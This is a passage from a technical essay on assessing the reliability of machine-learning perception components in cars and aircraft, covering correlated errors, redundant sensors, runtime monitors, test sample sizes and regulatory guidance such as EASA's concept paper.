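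The most useful study for a fault tree is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, because it measures how often both models are wrong, including the cases that a comparison of the two would miss. They gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

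P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one version of the experiment, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

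That conclusion holds for models that are often wrong. If each accepts 21% of false claims and the correlation is 0.26, the product of their error rates contributes 4.4 percentage points to the joint error and the correlation contributes 4.3. But if two detectors each fail only once in 10,000 inputs, the same correlation gives a joint failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. This is 2,600 times the product, and almost all of it comes from the correlation. The example with 0.1% difficult inputs corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, so it is less pessimistic than it may have looked.

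The correlation of 0.26 comes from language models judging written claims and may be quite different for detectors that seldom fail, so it isn't suitable for a car's fault tree. But given these measurements, it is unreasonable to assume a correlation near zero just because two models have different developers.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

Different types of sensors should differ more fundamentally than different networks do. A camera needs light from an outside source, while radar and lidar send out their own signals and measure distance directly. Darkness that keeps a camera from seeing therefore has little effect on radar or lidar.

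Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, bases its case for automated driving on a design it calls True Redundancy. One channel perceives the road with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar alone, and each must be good enough to drive the car. The company argues that it can validate each channel separately to a modest level, because both would rarely fail at the same moment. A network that merges all the sensor data at an early stage might perform better on average, but if it failed, the car would have no independent channel to fall back on.

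Tesla relies on cameras instead. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the software must decide which reading to use when they disagree. Such disagreements are a real problem. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but has the false alarms of both channels. Two channels that each cause unnecessary braking once in 1,000 hours would together cause it about once in 500 hours. If both must agree before the car brakes, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel can cause a crash. Redundancy therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless a third source can settle disagreements.

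The other objection is that redundant components may not fail independently. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the reasoning about difficult inputs to redundant hardware, whose failure probability varies with the environment. Because of this variation, components of the same type fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, while deliberately different ones can in theory do better. Cameras and lidar use different physical principles, but heavy rain or snow can degrade both at the same time, and a parked van can hide a child from both.

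Using different sensors also does nothing to make mistakes in the processing independent. Littlewood and colleagues accept that different sensors reduce the correlation between physical failures, but say this does not guarantee that design faults are independent. Two networks might both fail to recognise a person lying on the road because neither training set contained an example, or because the labellers for both followed the same instructions to mark only upright people. Both channels may also pass correct detections to the same planning program, which misjudges what the person will do.

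A manufacturer can measure the overlap by running both channels on the same drives and examining each obstacle that the first channel misses. The joint failure probability is the first channel's miss rate multiplied by the probability that the second channel misses the same obstacle. This conditional probability is like the beta factor for hardware, and a practical amount of test data can support modest claims about it. If the second channel detects all 44 of 44 obstacles that the first one missed, the manufacturer can be 99% confident that it catches at least 90% of the first channel's misses. If the first channel misses one obstacle in 10,000, collecting 44 misses takes about 440,000 encounters, and the result supports a joint failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵.

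To support 10⁻⁸, the second channel would have to miss no more than one in 10,000 of the first channel's misses. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 first-channel misses without a joint failure. Collecting that many would take 460 million encounters, as many as a direct test of the complete system. Testing the channels separately saves effort only if the manufacturer assumes that they fail independently, which it ought to prove.

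### A monitor in the fault tree

A monitor checks for signs that the main model is wrong or is working outside the conditions it was built for, and then warns a person or hands control to a backup. It doesn't perform the main model's task itself.

Warning the crew can make a system failure much less severe. Cima and colleagues analysed a system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and advise the pilot. They rate a complete loss of the system as minor if the crew receives a warning. Without a warning, they rate it as major even if no other aircraft is near, and hazardous if one poses a threat. The FAA's scale for airliners limits minor failures to 10⁻³ per flight hour and major failures to 10⁻⁵. A system that fails as often as the minor limit allows would therefore need a monitor that misses no more than one failure in 100. The analysis assumes that pilots keep looking out for traffic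 as carefully as they would without the system.

For a system with a backup, the failure probability has three parts:

P(failure) = p × m + p × (1 − m) × b₁ + (1 − p) × f × b₂.

Here p is the probability that the model is wrong, m is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm given that the model is wrong, and f is the probability that it raises an alarm given that the model is right. The backup fails with probability b₁ after a justified alarm and b₂ after a false one.

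The table compares two settings of the same monitor. Both assume the model is wrong once in 1,000 demands and the backup fails once in 100.

| | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Model failures that the monitor misses (m) | 10% | 5% |
| False alarms (f) | 1% | 5% |
| Failures that raise no alarm | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Backup failures after justified alarms | 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
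| Backup failures after false alarms | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the less sensitive setting, the system fails about a fifth as often as the model alone. With the more sensitive setting, the monitor misses half as many errors, but the system fails more than twice as often because false alarms keep replacing a good model with a worse backup. Even with the less sensitive setting, only about one alarm in 12 is justified. A pilot or driver may soon learn to ignore such alarms.

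False alarms also add up quickly when a monitor checks every image. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but this adds delay and works only if the false alarms don't cluster.

The value of m is the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on the model's actual errors. Suppose that a monitor recognises 99% of foggy images and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear ones. If half of the detector's misses happen in fog and half involve people with umbrellas in clear weather, the monitor fails to flag 1% of the fog misses and 99% of the umbrella misses. Its miss rate for the fault tree is then 50%, rather than the 1% measured on foggy images.

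The backup needs the same care. If the conditions that make the model fail also make the backup fail 30% of the time, the middle term in the less sensitive column rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and exceeds the other two combined.

### What monitors can detect

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the data for which the developers tested the model. Cima and colleagues describe several ways to build one:

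- Compare known conditions, such as altitude, speed and time of day, with their expected ranges.
- Measure the brightness, contrast or texture of the image. For small objects such as distant aircraft, it is better to measure each part of the image separately, because one part may be overexposed while the average looks normal.
- Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
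- Run several models and treat disagreement as a warning.

All four must condense a lot of information. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, for example, contains 786,432 numbers. If the reduced version is abnormal, so is the original, but a normal reduced version doesn't prove that the original is normal. Correcting the image beforehand can hide the problem, because a dark photograph brightened by software may have ordinary brightness but still lack the detail of one taken in daylight. Cima and colleagues therefore ask engineers to quantify how often abnormal inputs escape detection.

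An alternative is to use the network's own confidence. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that the network is right 70% of the time when it reports 70%. Cima and colleagues note that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, although developers can correct the scores afterwards. The correction relies on familiar data, so it may not hold for the unfamiliar inputs that a monitor is supposed to catch.

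Plausibility checks look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian who appears to move 10 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. Gorbett and colleagues used the same principle to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Depending on the dataset and model pair, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It missed every case in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, because those answers were consistent. Similarly, a car's plausibility check can't catch a detector that steadily reports an empty road when someone is there, because an empty road is plausible.

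Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to take claims that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random false claim above a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. A detector trained on the internal activity of one model did as well as one that used both, so the second model added nothing here. The drop on new data is a poor sign for monitors in general, because systems need them most in new conditions.

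A second detector can act as a monitor if the system treats any disagreement as an alarm. In the example with 0.1% difficult inputs, the second model is right in 90% of the cases where the first is wrong, so m is 10%. Such a monitor is useful, but an engineer who assumed independence would have estimated m at 0.01%.

### Conventional backups

A conventional program or a simple sensor may be easier to verify than a second network. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to account for such redundancy when they allocate requirements, because it may reduce the evidence needed for the learned component. In the simulated braking system that used the median of three distances, the camera needed no requirements whenever the two trusted sensors both worked as guaranteed.

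Some designers want to surround an unverified component with a trusted monitor, a switch and a backup. Cima and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if the output of a conventional vision program differs greatly from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as abnormal. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

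The approach suits hazards that are easy to recognise and have a simple remedy. An aviation standard for unmanned aircraft describes a monitor that prevents a human pilot from flying into the ground. In other cases, Cima and colleagues see four problems:

- There may be no simple safe state. Braking to a standstill usually works on a quiet taxiway, but it can be dangerous on a runway or a motorway.
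- Recognising danger may be as difficult as the original task. A monitor that checks whether a network has overlooked another aircraft must be able to detect aircraft itself.
- The switch adds new ways to fail. Cima and colleagues compare this with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where maintenance and safety tests triggered failures in complicated protective arrangements.
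- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures. It doesn't ensure that the main component works often enough to be useful.

They conclude that if a monitor has to be very complex, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main component. They would give a high assurance level to the network, its tracking software and its out-of-distribution detector together, and would keep that level even with a backup around them. This is a reasonable default for perception, where a simple check seldom covers the whole task. It is less convincing where an independent measurement is enough to detect the failure, as satellite navigation is when an aircraft has left the centreline.

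### Tracking as a filter for errors

Most perception systems also contain conventional tracking software, which combines detections from successive images. Cima and colleagues treat the network as a noisy sensor whose errors this software filters. They prefer networks that process single images, so that conventional software handles everything that depends on time.

Common tracking filters, such as the Kalman filter, assume that errors average to zero and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, from errors that tend to persist over many images because training data were scarce or the task is harder. Tracking, like the voting rule for airport signs, removes many of the isolated errors but few of the persistent ones.

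Averaging ten distance estimates, each with a typical error of 1 metre, reduces the error to 0.32 metres if the errors are independent, but only to 0.74 metres if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. If the network places every object 1 metre too far away, the average is still wrong by 1 metre, however many images the tracker combines. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the average error separately in different parts of the operating conditions and, where it isn't zero, to correct the training data or find another protection.

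## How much evidence shows that a component meets its requirement?

A requirement such as "no more than one missed airport sign in 5,000 approaches" is useful only if developers can show that the component meets it. They have to test the component on enough independent cases, and how many they need depends mostly on how strict the requirement is.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a component with failure probability p would get through only 5% of the time:

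(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If developers allow one or two failures during the test, they need more trials.

| Highest allowed rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs | 24,000 signs | 31,000 signs |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million hours | 63 million hours |
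| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

Developers have to choose the column before they start testing. If they extend the test after each failure until they reach a passing count, they no longer have 95% confidence.

The evidence in the first row is feasible to collect, because an aircraft that meets two no-entry signs per flight would encounter 15,000 of them in 7,500 flights. Three billion hours, however, is about 342,000 years of continuous operation.

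A component that only just meets its requirement will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the component needs a true failure rate of about a sixtieth of the limit.

### Why testing cannot confirm the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

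Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

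Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why testing has diminishing returns. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

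Littlewood and Strigini still consider such targets meaningful. Even if a critical system has only 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Faster testing can help if the system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

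Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Both are hard to ensure for a pedestrian detector, because its tests need realistic images with reliable labels. Other researchers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a general limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini reject any single limit for all systems.

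### How many images does a test need?

A limit on errors per image is much less strict. Pai calculates how many images developers need to estimate the sign detector's miss rate to within 0.012, which is half the gap between the rate allowed in tests and the rate allowed in use. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

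Pr(difference > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Pai allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the difference exceeds ε = 0.012. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images.

Halving the tolerance to 0.006 would quadruple the number of images needed to about 106,000. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so Pai regards its result as pessimistic and suggests a normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 0.1 and the original tolerance of 0.012, the approximation gives about 6,800 images.

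Both figures assume that the images are independent, but the 12 images of one sign are not. If the results for each pair of them have correlation r, the 12 images provide as much evidence as roughly 12 / (1 + 11r) independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 26,393 independent images therefore takes about 2,200 approaches if r is 0, 14,300 if r is 0.5, and 26,400 if r is 1.

Testing the per-sign requirement directly takes 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, so testing per image may save few approaches or none. With the normal approximation, the per-image test would take only about 3,700 approaches at a correlation of 0.5, but it would not show how often the misses cluster.

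More images also can't correct an unrepresentative sample. Driving past the same sign 1,000 times tests many lighting conditions but only one sign.

### What decomposition saves

Testing components separately saves the most effort when the harmful event is very rare. A manufacturer would need about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision to show directly, with 90% confidence, that a car has fewer than one collision per million kilometres. Vaicenavicius and colleagues cut this to 26,500 kilometres and 16,000 perception tests by treating obstacles and perception separately.

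In return, the manufacturer has to trust the model that connects the two measurements to a collision. If the model omits a way to crash, such as being hit from behind, more perception tests will not reveal the omission, but driving the whole car might.

Testing the whole car on the road requires few assumptions but a very long distance. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

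Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, and the total has grown since. Even if there had been no deaths, those 127 million miles would be less than half the distance required by the zero-failure rule for deaths. They are more than enough to assess more common crashes. If human drivers had a certain type of crash once per million miles, they would have about 127 over the same distance, so 60 by Waymo's cars would be a clear improvement.

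Mileage is strong evidence for the places and conditions in which the cars drove. However, the total usually combines many software versions, and it does little to help engineers decide how often the pedestrian detector can be allowed to fail.

### Starting with a prior belief

Developers usually know something about a component before the final test. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few engineers could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires only a partial belief about the failure rate and assumes the worst-case distribution consistent with that belief.

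Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and they want to show that it is at most p. The worst distribution consistent with their belief has probability θ at exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the component is unacceptable but as difficult as possible to expose. After n trials without a failure, their confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

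θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the airport signs, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵, they need about 3,900 trials to reach 95% confidence, rather than the 15,000 they would need without that prior belief. They need 11,000 if they are 70% sure and 15,500 if they are only 50% sure, so being 50% sure does not reduce the number of trials.

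Prior knowledge doesn't make it practical to show that a component meets the strictest targets either. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, engineers who are already 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

Such a belief is also hard to justify for a neural network. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) give two reasons. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and networks lack robustness, meaning that a small change to an image can change the answer. They propose measuring robustness and including it in the estimate of the failure rate.

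### Weighting robustness by use

Dong and colleagues start with the system, which in their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and uses a neural network to recognise six kinds of object. In a HAZOP study, they found that a wrong classification could reach the path-planning software and lead to erratic navigation or a collision. They turned such chains of events into a fault tree for the hazard of the vehicle coming too close to the equipment.

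If this hazard had a target, engineers could work down the tree to derive a limit on wrong classifications. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target on the performance of human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but note that data on this may be lacking. They set no numerical target, so the case demonstrates the procedure without producing a requirement for the network.

They then estimate the network's failure rate in four steps:

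1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Use operational data to estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls in cell i.
3. Test random inputs from the cell to estimate λᵢ, the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Add the results, weighted by use: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

This is the same failure probability that Pai uses, calculated cell by cell. If a cell accounts for 1% of use and the network is wrong 20% of the time there, that cell adds 0.2 percentage points to the failure probability.

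In an example with two-dimensional data and 62,500 cells, Dong and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.0049. The ordinary test error was 0.018, almost four times as high. They attribute the difference to the network's robustness, but they also assume that the data follow the operational profile. If the test data also follow it, the test error estimates the same quantity, so the two figures should be close.

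The estimate may be low partly because of how Dong and colleagues treat cells that contain no labelled data. They take the network's most common answer in the cell as correct, so a cell where the network is wrong 90% of the time counts as only 10% wrong. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more examples there.

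The published upper confidence limit, 0.004899, is also doubtful. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The reported variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the upper limit should be about 0.0088. The published limit is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

The space of possible photographs contains far too many cells to test them all. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, estimated the operational profile in this smaller space, and tested a random sample of its cells. The result depends on whether the compression keeps the features that matter.

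Dong and colleagues also used the method to compare training procedures. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle's network. However, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. They warn that such a loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness.

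### Uses and labels outside the test

Even a perfect estimate from test data does not cover use outside the intended conditions, and wrong labels can hide failures. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, set aside part of the error budget for each of these problems. In their example, a component recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany, and they require 99.99% confidence that it misses a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases.

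With 100,000 perfectly labelled images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149. A measured miss rate of 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the confidence requirement lowers the limit.

Kläs and colleagues combine the test result with evidence about the component in use:

P(miss without warning) ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g).

Here t is the upper limit on the miss rate in the intended conditions, o is the share of use outside those conditions, d is the share of misses that a monitor detects, and g is the share of out-of-scope use that the system recognises. The calculation counts the component as always wrong outside the intended conditions, which is the worst case. It also counts every wrong label as a hidden miss, so it adds the share of wrong labels to t.

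The table shows the highest upper limit on the measured miss rate that meets the target. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Evidence in the argument | Perfect labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor detects at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

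If test results are the only evidence, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. For a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a label error rate of 0.1% would be five times the target itself. More testing could not compensate for this, so developers would need better labels or evidence that wrong labels rarely hide misses.

The monitor in the example detects 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%, but Kläs and colleagues use the lower confidence limit of 30%. A network with 200 misses in 100,000 images would have an upper confidence limit of about 0.26% on its miss rate, so it would fail the requirement in every row of the table.

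The estimate of out-of-scope use is the weakest part of this argument because it relies partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues recommend detectors for unfamiliar images but doubt that engineers should give them numerical credit, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. They accept such credit for satellite positioning because engineers can estimate how reliably it shows that a car has left Germany.

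### Subjective logic

An estimated success rate of 65% may rest on 20 observations or 20,000. Subjective logic keeps track of this difference by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose a detector finds r people and misses s. With the usual setting for two outcomes,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

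The expected success rate is belief + base rate × uncertainty, where the base rate is the success rate assumed before any evidence. If a detector finds 5 people and misses 17, belief is 0.208, disbelief is 0.708 and uncertainty is 0.083. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected success rate is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25.

Each opinion corresponds to a standard probability distribution (a beta distribution), so subjective logic adds no information to the data. Its advantage is a set of rules for combining opinions from different sources while tracking how much evidence supports each one. An opinion's uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it can be low even if they are all unrepresentative.

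In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024), Burton, Herd and Zacchi use subjective logic to judge whether a learned component fulfils a safety contract. They suggest that subjective logic could also help engineers choose target values that satisfy the system's safety objectives, but Pai objects that they don't explain how.

### Separate estimates for each situation

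A single average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this problem with subjective logic. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as a clear day or a rainy night, maintain a separate opinion for each, and combine the opinions according to how often each situation occurs.

Developers can collect the evidence in shadow mode, in which the component processes real sensor data but does not control the car. If they are unsure which situation an observation belongs to, they can divide it between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that a miss occurred in rain and a 20% chance that it occurred in dry weather, it counts as 0.8 of a miss for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

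Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operations across eight situations with known failure rates, and the method's estimates moved towards those rates. They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
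| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Pooling the results hides the poor performance in fog. Combining the separate opinions gives the same average of 0.653, but the uncertainty is 21 times higher because some situations have little data. Engineers could restrict use in foggy twilight or collect more images in those conditions.

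Twenty-two observations are enough to suggest a serious problem, because a detector with a true success rate of 65% would find five or fewer of 22 people in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, but several of the people may have appeared in the same image.

With very little data, the base rate largely determines the estimate. The detector encountered one truck on a foggy night and missed it, but its expected success rate in that situation was still 0.33, only because the base rate was 0.5. Engineers should treat that figure as a reason to collect data rather than a measurement.

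Dividing the data into more situations also requires more testing. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations. Testing each situation to a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take almost 900 million trials in total, all without a failure. Broader situations need less data, but they may hide clusters. Herd and colleagues give the example of dark clothing at night, which their categories do not separate from other clothing.

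### Evidence after drift or retraining

All these methods assume that the component and its operating conditions stay the same. The operational profile can drift as new vehicles appear, signs change or a manufacturer expands to another city. Retraining replaces the network and invalidates different evidence than drift does.

| Evidence | Conditions change | Network changes |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in each situation | Keep if the situation itself looks the same | Measure again |
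| Frequency of each situation | Measure again | Keep |
| Labelled test images | Add examples of the new conditions | Keep, but limit reuse |
| Share of misses that a monitor detects | Check in the new conditions | Measure again |
| Link between errors and crashes | Check for new scenarios | Keep if the rest of the car is unchanged |

Separate estimates for each situation are useful when only the frequencies of the situations change. If a car begins to drive at night more often, engineers can recalculate the average miss rate from the existing estimates. They need new tests if conditions at night are different, for example because a new city has poorer street lighting.

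Kläs and colleagues let the share of out-of-scope use grow over time, so the safety argument holds only for a limited period. Suppose testing shows that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the target is 0.2%, and out-of-scope use starts at zero and grows by 0.05 percentage points a year. Without monitors, the argument stops holding after two years, even if the network doesn't change.

CUBICS has no such expiry. It gives old and new observations equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that outdated evidence can make it overconfident. If a detector missed 1% of a million old observations and its miss rate then rises to 5%, the overall estimate after 10,000 new observations is only 1.04%. Engineers could give older observations less weight or analyse recent data separately.

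A retrained network needs new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty correction to software can make it less reliable by an unlimited amount. To be confident that a correction has not made the software less reliable, developers have to run the new version for a long time without the correction causing a failure.

Developers can still use some of the evidence about the old network. Whenever the new network is wrong, either the old one is wrong too or the two disagree. The new network's failure rate is therefore at most the old network's rate plus the rate at which only the new network fails. Software can find disagreements in unlabelled recordings, so people need to check only those cases.

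For example, suppose tests have shown that the old sign detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs. If developers then find no sign in 30,000 recorded approaches that the new detector misses and the old one detects, the new detector misses fewer than 2 in 10,000. If each of the two results has 95% confidence, the combined confidence is at least 90%. A fresh test of the new detector would take only 15,000 approaches, but far more labelling.

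Reusing a labelled test set can weaken the evidence it provides. If developers choose ten networks in advance and test them all on the same images, Pai's calculation requires about 34,400 images instead of 26,393 for the same overall confidence. But if they use the results to decide how to train the next network, that network may be adapted to the test images, and the calculation no longer applies. Developers therefore need to keep some recordings out of both training and routine testing.

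## What do regulators and standards bodies accept?

A manufacturer must convince an authority to accept both its requirement and the evidence for it. Conventional rules set a failure rate for hardware and an assurance level for software. A learned component is software, so under these rules it would have only an assurance level, but its errors are frequent enough to measure, so it could also have a failure rate. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plant handle this choice differently, and many documents on machine learning are still guidance or drafts.

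### EASA's guidance for aviation

EASA's *Concept Paper* gives the most detailed treatment. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers machine-learning systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under their oversight (Level 2). These AI levels grade a system's authority and are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on how severe a failure would be. EASA describes the paper as a basis for later rules, but applicants can already use it to prepare for certification.

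EASA wants systems with learned components to be at least as safe as conventional ones, with as little change as possible to the usual safety assessment. Applicants still identify hazards, set targets, choose an architecture and allocate assurance levels. They now also have to choose performance metrics, list the component's failure modes, deal with inputs outside the intended conditions, and identify sources of uncertainty.

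When the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA expects a machine-learning component's metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. This rules out relying on a score such as mean average precision, because it combines missed objects and false detections, and a fault tree needs a separate probability for each.

EASA points out that aviation already deals with uncertainty. Data on hardware failures are also imprecise, and existing guidance tells applicants to allow for this. But the comparison is limited, because the FAA tolerates an error of a factor of three in such calculations, while clustered misses could make the airport sign detector hundreds of times less reliable than the independent model predicts.

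The paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and applicants must allow for it in any quantitative assessment. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, for example when the training data contain no snow. EASA addresses it through "learning assurance", a set of objectives for how developers collect data and train and test models. This is reasonable, since nobody can measure the effect of conditions that the data omit. But the calculated failure probability then leaves out epistemic uncertainty, so it may be most misleading for the components whose data have the largest gaps.

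### The nine-step example

EASA gives an example of how to get from a network's performance to safety requirements. The airport sign detector shows its nine steps in practice.

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it. The network looks for signs in camera images, and ordinary code counts the detections.
2. List the component's failure modes. It can miss a sign or report one that doesn't exist.
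3. Choose metrics and provisional limits, such as a maximum miss rate per image.
4. Translate the metrics into probabilities. A miss rate of 10% on representative test images becomes a probability of 0.1 per image.
5. Estimate how much worse the network might perform on new data, and add a margin. Pai's margin is 0.024.
6. Recalculate the probability with the margin, which gives 0.124.
7. Work out how the conventional processing changes the result. With independent misses, the rule that requires six detections in 12 images gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.
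8. Study the inputs on which the network does unusually badly, and find a remedy, such as restricting where the system may operate or changing its architecture.
9. Derive the safety requirements from all of this.

If the margin in step 5 is too large to be practical, EASA suggests constraining the training process to get a tighter bound, or changing the system around the network. Applicants can calculate the margin from the model's complexity or estimate it from validation data. Most will probably choose validation data, since Delseny and colleagues found the classical theoretical bounds to be weak. EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a research project on such guarantees. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the project's first findings went into Issue 2.

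The order of the steps is a weakness because step 7 uses an average miss rate and difficult inputs come up only in step 8, where the suggested remedies are changes to the design or its use. If there are 1% of signs that the network misses in nearly every image, step 7 still gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 50 times too low. EASA warns applicants to take into account that these errors are averages, but it doesn't explain how. A careful applicant would go back from step 8 to the fault tree and add a separate branch for the difficult signs.

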